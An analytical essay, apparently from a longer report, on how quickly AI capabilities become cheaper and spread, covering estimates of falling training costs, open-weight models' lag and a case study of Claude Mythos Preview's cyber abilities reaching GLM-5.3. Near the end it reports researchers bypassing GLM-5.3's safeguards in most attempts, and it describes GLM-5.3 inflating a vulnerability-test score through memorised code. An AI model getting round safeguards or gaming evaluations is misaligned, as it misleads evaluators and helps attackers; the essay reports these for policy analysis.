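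A laser process that any country could build cheaply would again lower the cost of getting fissile material. But the American attempt took 27 years and failed, and keeping lasers working on an industrial scale may be harder than building a simple centrifuge. A government that only wanted material for a few bombs would have little reason to wait for lasers.

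## How fast the cost of training a fixed capability falls

After inflation, the price of enrichment has fallen by about 1.4 percent a year since 1971. The computing needed to train an AI model of a given ability falls much faster, but estimates range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. They differ partly because the data are poor and partly because researchers measure different things. For a well-equipped developer trying to match a recent model, roughly tenfold a year seems the best guess, though the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. The fall seems to be much slower for very small models.

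### Measuring the fall

The simplest method is to choose a level of performance, such as a test score, and find the fewest operations anyone needed to reach it each year. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* for AlexNet, the leading image-recognition model of 2012. They re-implemented 15 open-source models and found that the computing needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold, according to *Revisiting algorithmic progress* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The requirement halved every 16 months, falling about 1.7-fold a year.

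The measured fall in cost depends heavily on the capability level chosen. An old method can reach an easy level with modest extra computing but might need an enormous amount to reach a hard one, so newer methods seem to save little at the easy level and a great deal at the hard one. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) calculates that choosing an easy or a hard level could change Hernandez and Brown's estimate by about a factor of ten.

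The cost of training also depends on how many operations a dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by about 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Nvidia's GB300, for example, costs about 5.5 times what its P100 did in 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance.

The two gains multiply. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a capability sixfold in a year, while a dollar comes to buy 1.49 times as much of it:

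6 × 1.49 ≈ 8.9

A training run that costs $90 million would then cost about $10 million a year later. The two ends of Epoch AI's range for chips give 8.2 and 10.0 instead of 8.9, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the other factor.

Chip figures also have limits. A similar series, Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), covers only the purchase price, not electricity or cooling, and uses theoretical peak speeds. Multiplying the savings from chips and methods assumes that the developer buys new chips. A developer with a fixed stock of old or smuggled chips gets only the sixfold saving from better methods.

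### The estimates, from threefold to sixtyfold

For years the standard figure was threefold. It comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well they predicted two kinds of text, Wikipedia articles and a collection called the Penn Treebank. Models rarely reach exactly the same score, so the researchers fitted a scaling law in which each year's progress has the same effect as making the model and its training data larger. For a model with *N* parameters and *D* words of data, *t* years after the start,

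effective size = *N* × e^(*gt*)
effective data = *D* × e^(*ht*)

where *g* and *h* are the yearly rates of improvement. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so the two rates add up. If better methods doubled the effective size every 24 months and the effective data every 12, for example, effective compute would double every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

Ho and colleagues also found a halving time of about eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. This is a fall of about 2.8-fold a year. They studied only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and left out post-training, which is everything done to the model afterwards.

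The original interval was too narrow. A recalculation with updated data put the yearly fall in the cost of training a fixed capability between 1.5-fold and 64-fold. The method also wrongly treats all developers at a given date as equally skilled, and the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could cut the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

A different group under the same first author, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around the shortage of long-running tests. Most AI tests are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. The researchers therefore put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, using the formula

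score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the difficulty of the test, *α* is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a test scores 50 percent. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took both.

They then related capability to training compute *F*:

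*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of extra computing and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. To find *k*, they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained each generation at several sizes with the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a fixed capability fell by

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 5.9

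or about sixfold a year. But *k* depends on only twelve models. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold fall, and Llama 3.1 alone gives twentyfold. In Llama 3.1 extra computing appears to help less, so the formula credits more of the industry's progress to better methods. Ho and colleagues put the whole range at 1 to 50, and 1 would mean no fall at all.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Aaron Scher, MIRI, 2025) gives the highest of the well-known estimates. Scher returned to the simple method of tracking the least training compute that any model had needed to reach a given score. He used an index that averages ten tests, set a threshold at every five points, and covered 2023 to 2025. The median fall across the thresholds was 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the thresholds he trusted most was 57-fold a year, which he rounds to 60.

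The 60-fold estimate depends heavily on one threshold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports that the computing needed to score 45 fell at a rate of 30,000-fold a year, based on six models released within seven months. Without that threshold, and with Scher's other weights unchanged, the average falls from 57-fold to about 25-fold. Three of the lower thresholds have more than two years of data, and their rates are 16-fold, 11-fold and 9-fold a year. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

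He also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B used roughly a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier, and outperformed it. At that rate, the compute needed would fall about 40-fold a year. A single pair can't establish a trend, but both models were among the most efficient of their time, so the older one was not an especially weak baseline.

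### Why the estimates disagree

Unlike the leader, a developer that follows knows the goal is achievable, can copy leaked or published methods, and can train its model on a stronger model's answers. Scher wanted to measure how quickly followers catch up, so he included models trained on stronger models' answers. Ho, Denain and colleagues wanted to measure how fast methods improve at the frontier, so they excluded such models where they could identify them. Scher's question matters more for the spread of a dangerous capability, since an actual follower would use every shortcut it could.

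The estimates also cover different amounts of post-training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a later review that Ho wrote alone, cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, scored on some science and mathematics tests as if they had been trained with ten times more compute. The 2024 study counts none of these gains. Scher includes them, although part of the saving in training is offset by the extra computing a reasoning model needs each time somebody uses it.

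Developers also increasingly train for the tests that everyone reports, so newer models' scores overstate their ability at other tasks. Scher's index includes tasks in which a model has to operate software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023. This makes the older models look weak and matching them look cheap.

Missing data can exaggerate the fall as well. Nobody outside OpenAI has a good figure for the computing behind its model o1, so the series for a score of 45 starts instead with Grok 3, which used an enormous amount. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold about a week later with far less. No one had invented a much better way to train models in that week. (When Scher removed both Grok 3 and a large Llama model that a critic had objected to, the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16.)

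Even so, Scher and the critic made similar forecasts. Training DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations. Scher predicted that a year later somebody would match its score with about 1.9 × 10^23 operations, a twentyfold reduction. The critic predicted 3 × 10^23, about a thirteenfold reduction, but warned that scores like these overstate real progress.

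*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) puts together three estimates of about three- or fourfold a year. Their agreement can mislead, because the one from *The Price of Progress* (2025) is about the price of running models, while the 2024 study is about training them.

Epoch AI's review gives a best guess of a tenfold fall per year, counting post-training, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and admits that his guess might be different on another day. He still thinks a fall of several-fold a year is likely, because quite different methods all suggest one. As a further check, he compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI trained five years later with about the same amount of computing. The newer model does much better on a test of general knowledge, and the difference implies a fall of two- to fivefold a year.

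The most careful recent experiment found a much slower fall, of 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models from scratch using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They kept everything else as similar as they could, so they didn't have to infer anything from companies' incomplete disclosures. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, about a millionth of what GPT-4 took, and they did no post-training.

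The last column of this table multiplies each central estimate by 1.49 for better chips.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in computing | Range given | Yearly fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, public methods and data, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 | 2.3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 at first, later 1.5 to 64 | 4.2-fold |
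| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models on 38 tests | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 9-fold |
| Epoch AI | Best guess from all the evidence | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 15-fold |
| MIRI, median | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 2 to 200 (around a guess of 20) | 24-fold |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 57-fold | As above | 85-fold |

Official assessments have been slow to incorporate the newer work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still relied on a 2024 study for its figure on algorithmic efficiency.

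### Better data

"Algorithmic progress" may be the wrong name for much of this. Nearly six years passed between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which was released at the end of 2024. If methods had become ten times more efficient each year, they would have improved almost a millionfold in that time. Ho finds it hard to believe that the differences between the two models' designs account for so large a gain.

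Better training data accounts for part of the fall in cost. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, contrasts Llama 2, which was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, with the newer Qwen3, which was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure internet forums from 2008, but nobody tests for that. In Patel and Han's experiment, six years of better data cut the computing needed twelvefold, compared with 3.7-fold for six years of better model designs and training methods.

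Whether the gains come from data or algorithms matters for control because data can be easier or harder to get than an algorithm. Patel and Han used collections that anyone can download, so those gains are available to everyone. But leading companies also pay for data they don't share. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion, and Ho thinks OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data. A small group can't easily replicate that data unless it uses a leading model to generate its own.

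### Savings that appear only at scale

The main doubt about these averages is whether they apply to small developers. Some inventions save the same fraction of computing in training runs of any size, but others save a great deal in large runs and little in small ones.

Suppose a new method needs as much computation as the old one for a run of 10^15 operations, but the factor by which it reduces computation grows tenfold each time the old method's run gets a thousand times larger.

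| Computing needed with the old method | Saving | Computing needed with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | none | 10^15 |
| 10^18 | 10-fold | 10^17 |
| 10^21 | 100-fold | 10^19 |
| 10^24 | 1,000-fold | 10^21 |

Suppose a scale-dependent invention lets a developer with 10^17 operations get what used to take 10^18, and a developer with 10^21 get what used to take 10^24. The larger developer's gain is a hundred times greater. But the capability that used to take 10^24 operations now takes a thousandth as many, although the small developer still has 10,000 times too few to reach it. Scale-dependent inventions therefore keep small developers behind while reducing the compute that an advanced capability requires.

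Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for such effects in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing recent improvements one at a time from a small transformer and measuring how much more computing it then needed. Most of the improvements had each cut the computing needed by less than half. Their savings also overlapped, so multiplying them together gave too high a total. It predicted that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design, but the measured figure was 7.9.

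Unlike the other changes, the switch from the LSTM to the transformer saved more computing at larger sizes. The transformer needed about an eighth as much computing as the LSTM to reach an easy level of performance, and about 1/29 as much to reach a harder one. Extending the two curves to the size of a typical notable model in 2023 gives a 352-fold saving for an early transformer. This dependence on size may partly explain why estimates of the transformer's value vary so much. Scher and his co-authors on the draft treaty, for example, cite a sevenfold figure.

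Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing computing between a larger model and more data, adds another 3.7-fold gain at that size. All the scale-independent improvements together add 2.6-fold. The total gain between 2012 and 2023 is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale comes from Chinchilla scaling and the preceding change. For a tiny run of 10^16 operations, the total might be only 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year, which is less than the gain from better chips. The researchers' rough allowances for better data raise the figure for small runs to about 76-fold, or 1.5-fold a year, close to the 1.57 that Patel and Han found in a different experiment.

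The calculation also shows that a past rate can be misleading. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as training runs get larger, so efficiency measured against an LSTM seems to improve every year, even if nobody invents anything. The same models may show no improvement when compared with another transformer. A government that wants to control a capability found in a current model needs to know how much cheaper that capability will become from now on, and its current cost already reflects the savings from abandoning the LSTM.

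The large figures are extrapolations from experiments on models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Reaching the scale of 2023 requires extending the LSTM curve by about five orders of magnitude. Scher found that the computing needed to match a given model's performance fell quickly even though nearly all the models in his data are transformers, so the switch from LSTMs cannot explain that fall. Better data, reasoning and imitation of stronger models are more likely causes, but no one has established how much these depend on scale.

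Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They trained two small copies of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and added some improvements they expected to work at any scale and others they expected to need a large scale. A figure above 1 means that the improvement saved computing.

| Change to the model | Smaller model | Larger model |
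|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (expected to help at any scale) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings (expected to help at any scale) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these with FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of the model | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (expected to need scale) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (expected to need scale) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The changes expected to need scale improved as the model grew, but only from harming performance to doing roughly no harm. The changes expected to work at any scale lost much of their benefit in a model barely twice as large. Sanderson and colleagues take the experiment as support for their distinction, but two sizes so close together can't show what happens in a model a thousand times larger. Their case for large gains that depend on scale comes mostly from published results, such as a 20- to 50-fold saving when the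 transformer first appeared.

### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

People who doubt that chip controls work often point to DeepSeek-V3. American export controls limited DeepSeek's access to the best chips, yet the company trained a model close to the frontier in 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, which are less powerful than Nvidia's H100s. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which performed about as well or worse, took 30.84 million hours on H100s. At $3 per chip-hour, the price in Karpathy's GPT-2 calculation, training would have cost about $8.4 million for DeepSeek-V3 and $93 million for Llama.

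Meta had released its model only five months earlier. An elevenfold saving in five months implies a saving of more than 300-fold a year, far above any serious estimate, so the comparison must exaggerate the trend. Scher's critic says Meta is widely seen as having used a lot of computing to make up for inefficient methods when it trained Llama 3.1. The hours are also for different chips doing different kinds of arithmetic, and they leave out the research before the final run. Some people doubt that DeepSeek's figure is accurate.

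Even if that is so, DeepSeek-V3 was still far beyond what a small group could train. Its 2.788 million GPU-hours would take about two months on 2,000 chips, and about 20 years on the 16 chips that MIRI's draft treaty would leave uninspected. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, adds that DeepSeek's most valuable methods work best at large scale. One of them was mixture of experts, a design in which only part of a very large model processes each word. Gundlach and colleagues treat the same design as a twofold saving at every scale, so researchers disagree even about which inventions need scale.

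DeepSeek's chief executive said that bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. So although DeepSeek-V3 shows that a capable company can do a great deal with restricted hardware, it is weak evidence that hardware no longer matters.

### Whether less computing would slow the research

Researchers need computing for experiments as well as for final training runs. If the most valuable ideas can be tested only in large experiments, a government that restricted computing would also slow the fall in cost. Josephson, who worked on the study with Sanderson, thinks restrictions would slow progress but not stop it completely. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good at small scale and fail at large scale. A laboratory without a large cluster can't tell in advance which ideas will fail.

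Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up AI research, disagrees. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few organisations can afford frontier training runs. Josephson replies that an experiment that leading companies now call small may use hundreds of H100s, far more than an independent researcher can get.

The history of the transformer is a problem for Josephson's side. According to Sanderson and colleagues, training the largest model in the 2017 paper that introduced it took about 2.3 × 10^19 operations, and the model matched an older system that had used 50 times as many. MIRI's draft treaty leaves training runs below 10^22 operations unrestricted, a limit more than 400 times higher. The treaty's computing limits on their own would therefore have allowed the most important invention of the period, which helps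 explain why the draft also restricts research directly.

Gundlach and colleagues argue instead that if much of the measured progress comes from using a few inventions at ever larger scale, it will stop when training runs stop growing, whether or not people are still inventing things. This seems right for the frontier, but it applies less well to a follower, who is trying to repeat something at a scale that others have already passed and can learn from smaller experiments than the leaders need.

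Better data is another way around the bottleneck. Ho points out that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. He attributes the improvement more to data than to scale. Choosing good data may need only modest experiments. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, told Patel and Han that many past improvements in data look like things automated researchers could simply have tried and measured.

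If AI systems take over more of the research, the effect of a limit on computing becomes harder to predict. Economic models of this often use a number *r*, defined so that doubling all the research effort so far multiplies efficiency by 2^*r*. If *r* is above 1, AI that does research can improve itself faster and faster. Published estimates of *r* range from below 1 to above it. Ho expects a shortage of computing to slow this self-improvement, but he still sees about a 15 percent chance of a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency in a single year once AI research is automated. None of the thresholds proposed so far would still work after such a gain.

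### The price of repeating GPT-2

The cost of reproducing an old model avoids many of these problems, because someone has paid it. According to Karpathy's figures, the cost of training GPT-2 fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 in 2026, or about 590-fold in seven years, which is 2.5-fold a year.

If a dollar bought 49 percent more computing each year, better chips account for about 16-fold of the fall, which leaves about 36-fold, or 1.7-fold a year, for better methods and data. This split is approximate because Epoch AI's 49 percent is for buying chips and Karpathy's figures are for renting them. Still, 1.7-fold a year is the same as the rate for AlexNet between 2012 and 2019, and only a little above what Patel and Han measured when they started from GPT-2's methods and data.

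These three results agree well, but all are for small models. If many savings appear only at scale, the price of matching a current model will probably fall faster than the price of matching GPT-2 did. Current models also get much of their ability from post-training, which GPT-2 never had. Post-training is only a few years old as a field, so it probably has more easy improvements left.

Other differences could slow the fall. GPT-2's methods are public, and hobbyists can try an idea on a model of that size in an afternoon, which nobody can do with a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars and depends on private data. Patel and Han also suspect that carefully filtered data helps small models more than large ones, because small models have less room for useless material. Matching GPT-2 only requires passing a set of fairly easy tests, whereas helping someone through months of laboratory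 work may require abilities that no short test measures.

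## How soon others can run a capability they did not train

Even if the price of training a model falls tenfold a year, a $100 million training run will still cost $1 million two years later. Most people who get a new AI capability won't wait for that, because they will run a model that somebody else paid to train. They may have one within a year.

### One training run, any number of copies

A country that wants ten simple warheads needs ten times as much fissile material as a country that wants one. At 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium each, the ten take about 48,000 SWU of enrichment instead of 4,800. If *P* is the cost of the enrichment plant and *m* is the cost of making one bomb's worth of uranium in it, the material for *n* bombs costs

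*P* + *n* × *m*

A developer that pays *T* to train a model and *r* to run one copy for a year can run *n* copies for

*T* + *n* × *r*

The two formulas have the same form, but sharing a model's weights has a more lasting effect than sharing uranium. If a country hands over enough uranium for one bomb, the recipient avoids the cost of a plant only until it wants a second bomb. Anyone who receives a model's weights avoids *T* permanently, whether the file comes from the developer or from an earlier recipient.

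GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), has 744 billion parameters, according to Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*. At one byte per parameter, it would fit on a portable hard drive, so copying even a model this large is nearly free. Running it takes more equipment, because the chips have to hold the parameters in memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least ten of them, or roughly $300,000 of hardware at 2025 prices. Most users would rent the chips instead.

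### Release, theft and imitation

The simplest way for a capability to spread is for a developer to publish the model's weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer can't undo this decision because people can then remove the safeguards and run copies on private machines that nobody monitors.

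The developer chooses when to publish. In August 2026 Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, but held back the weights for two weeks so that vetted security partners could test it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as its reason for such a delay. Two weeks is short, but a longer delay would work the same way.

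Stealing a model's weights can remove the delay altogether, but how far the model then spreads depends on the thief. A spy agency would probably keep the weights secret, whereas posting them online would have the same effect as an open release. Successful thefts may never become public, so nobody can calculate a typical delay for them. Using a company's model without permission, as a group reportedly did with Claude Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors, is less serious than stealing the weights, because the company can cut off access once it notices.

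A developer can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which researchers call distillation. This still takes a training run, but a less expensive one, and the result depends on which requests the stronger model answers. In 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found it far behind the leading American models at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. The Decoder suggested in its headline that distillation may explain the gap. This is only a guess, but it would make sense if the American models refuse most requests for exploits, since an imitator would have few good answers to learn from. If it is correct, safeguards and restricted access slow down imitators as well as criminals.

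### How far open models trail

Open release is the only one of these channels whose delay outsiders can measure. They usually take the best open-weight model and check how long ago closed models reached the same level. The broadest of several such estimates in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones on that index by an average of four months, or 8 points. This is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

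AISI tested the cyberattack abilities of GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks. The short tasks ranged from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. On the simulated networks, a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 performed about as well on the short tasks as closed models from four months earlier, and got about as far on the 32-step attack as a model from nearly seven months earlier.

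| Estimate | Date | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General capability of GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber capability of GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber capability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
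| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber capability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

All the estimates put the lag in months, but they differ in most other respects. In their tests, CAISI found open models closer to the frontier on cyber skills than in general, while Epoch AI found them further away. AISI thought the cyber gap had narrowed, based on a lag of 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of models from January to September 2025. Epoch AI's later figure for GLM-5.3 gives no sign of further narrowing, but this may mean very little because it and AISI use different tests.

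The lag also depends on which models are compared, which an average doesn't show. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the Epoch index. That falls between GPT-5, which scored 150.0 the previous August, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 in November. Kimi K2.6 was therefore between five and eight months behind. Each score has a margin of error several points wide, so the index can't measure the lag more precisely.

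Every figure in the table measures a past lag, and future lags may differ. Open models that now match a closed model from six months ago may need more than six months to match today's best closed model if the frontier has just made an unusually large jump. AISI saw such a jump in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it said its results did not predict whether open models would reproduce it. It also warned that a lag measured on cyber skills gives no information about other capabilities. The figures therefore can't show how soon an open model would match a closed one at helping somebody with a biological weapon.

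### Scores and practical use

Test scores probably make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from January 2025, came close to OpenAI's best models on popular tests, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". They think this changed in the summer of 2026, when GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding jobs that had made Anthropic rich. If they are right, open models lagged much longer in practical use than in test scores, at least for a while.

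One cause is that developers can train for tests whose questions are public. A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions the developers are less likely to have seen. The private figure may be somewhat too high, because people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the Chinese models, and a badly configured host makes a model look worse than it is.

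Memory can inflate a score even when nobody intends it. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes how the security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, code that the model reproduced from memory contributed to the result. A model that remembers the original code can spot what has changed, but this doesn't help it find an unknown flaw in a program it has never seen. Irregular had also noticed the same behaviour in closed models, so memory doesn't necessarily favour open ones.

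A test on new material gave a more worrying result. The Israeli company A Security built web applications with planted flaws specially for the test, so no model could have trained on them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws in every run and GLM-5.3 found 86 percent. They matched or beat five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The test did not compare them with Mythos Preview or any other Anthropic model, and the task was narrow, with each model following up the same 100 leads. Open models may well be almost level with closed ones on short, well-defined tasks and further behind on long ones, which is also what AISI found.

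For misuse, long tasks probably matter more. An attacker who can already break into a company needs help only with particular steps, and an open model that does those steps well is dangerous when he uses it. An unskilled attacker needs a model that can carry out the whole attack, and open models take longer to catch up on that.

### What it costs to run a fixed capability

An open model as large as GLM-5.2 still needs several expensive chips, so another useful measure is the time until a frontier capability can run on a gaming graphics card. Epoch AI's most recent estimate, from August 2025, was a year or less. The estimate also relies on test scores, and a small model has less room for knowledge the tests don't cover, so the wait could be longer in practice. But the card's owner needs no permission or account and leaves no rental record, so controls on computing would have to cover gaming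 hardware to stop him.

Others can rent computing or pay a company for each use, and the price has been falling. Companies charge by the token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. Epoch AI estimates that the price per token for a given level of performance has fallen by a median of 50-fold a year. *The Price of Progress*, a November 2025 study by Gundlach and co-authors, reports that the price of a given benchmark performance has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year. In August 2026, Zhu found that whether the price per task had risen or fallen depended on the period chosen.

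These results can all be true because they measure the prices of different things. A reasoning model may have a low price per token but generate thousands of tokens before it answers. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Price per million tokens | Tokens per problem | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $10.00 | 1,000 | 1 cent |
| A year later, the cheapest model with the same score | $0.20 | 8,000 | 0.16 cents |
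| A year later, the best model | $4.00 | 10,000 | 4 cents |

The price per token for the same score has fallen 50-fold, but the cost of solving the problem has fallen only about sixfold because the new model uses eight times as many tokens. Someone who always uses the best model now pays four times as much per problem as before. The cost of a task can rise in periods when new models use more tokens and fall in periods when companies cut prices. The middle row, the cost of solving the problem at the same score, is the relevant one for the spread of a dangerous capability, since a criminal who needs a fixed level of help has no reason to pay for more.

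AISI's tests give some actual prices for equal results. On tasks that both models always solved, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. In a second pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. If prices kept falling at those rates for a year, they would fall 15-fold and about 9,000-fold. Two such pairs are too few to establish a yearly rate, and these are advertised prices, which depend on the companies' profit margins as well as their computing costs.

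Cheaper models can also accomplish less. A full attempt at AISI's 32-step attack cost about $85 with either Opus model and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports a similar result from Vals, a company that evaluates AI, which tested newer models later in 2026. A DeepSeek model reached 73 percent of the objectives in two simulated break-ins at $2 to $3 an attempt, while OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak reached 81 percent at $17 to $46. In the harder of the two break-ins, DeepSeek's model reached 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's reached 27.

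At these prices, the disagreement over yearly rates hardly matters to a criminal planning to extort money from a company, who can afford $85 as easily as $1. The obstacle is the lack of a model that has the capability and will use it for him, so the date of the first suitable open release matters much more than how quickly the price falls afterwards. Price matters more to an attacker who wants to run the same attack against a million targets.

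### Claude Mythos Preview, from April to November 2026

The cyber abilities of Mythos Preview are the best-documented case so far of a dangerous capability that one company restricted and others later approached. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. On CyberGym, a test of exploiting real software flaws, it scored 83.1 percent, compared with 66.6 percent for Opus 4.6, from two months earlier, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the company worried most about the model's ability to turn individual flaws into building blocks for an attack and combine them into a complete one. This ability was a main reason Anthropic gave the model only to the partners in Project Glasswing.

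OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the other model in which AISI saw an unusually large jump, the same month and sold access to it over the internet. Paying customers could therefore use a model fairly close to Mythos Preview almost at once, though under OpenAI's supervision. Glasswing gave defenders a head start only over attackers who needed to use a model without supervision.

The partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that Mozilla, the security company Palo Alto Networks and others used the model to find and repair flaws in their own products. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) noted a spike in publicly disclosed vulnerabilities after the announcement.

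It is less certain how much of this the model caused. Mediafax reprints a social-media post about a study of 13 large American companies with access. Measured against 267 Chinese technology firms without access, the number of flaws the 13 disclosed rose by about 120 percent, from a base of 29 per firm a month. Measured against 26 large companies from outside China, the rise was about 40 percent. Anthropic chose the 13, so they may have differed from the comparison firms in other ways.

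Finding a flaw also protects nobody until users install the fix. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could use fixes to the Firefox browser to create working exploits after Mozilla published the fixed code but before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who fix many flaws quickly may therefore show attackers what to target unless the updates reach users just as quickly.

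Open models approached the strongest closed models in steps. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, Sivesind wrote that a freely available Chinese model now performed on par with one of America's most restricted systems at finding software vulnerabilities. That was true, at most, for narrow bug-finding tasks. CAISI's full assessment found the model "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" on cyber skills. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 that summer. It scored 32 percent in CAISI's assessment on ExploitBench, a test built on 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on the same test, according to the post that Mediafax reprints.

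GLM-5.3 closed most of that gap. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own trials on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56. Z.ai had built safeguards into GLM-5.3, but Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass them in 64 to 100 percent of attempts. They concluded that models similar to Mythos Preview had "now arrived" outside Anthropic's control. By this measure, the defenders' head start lasted between four and five months.

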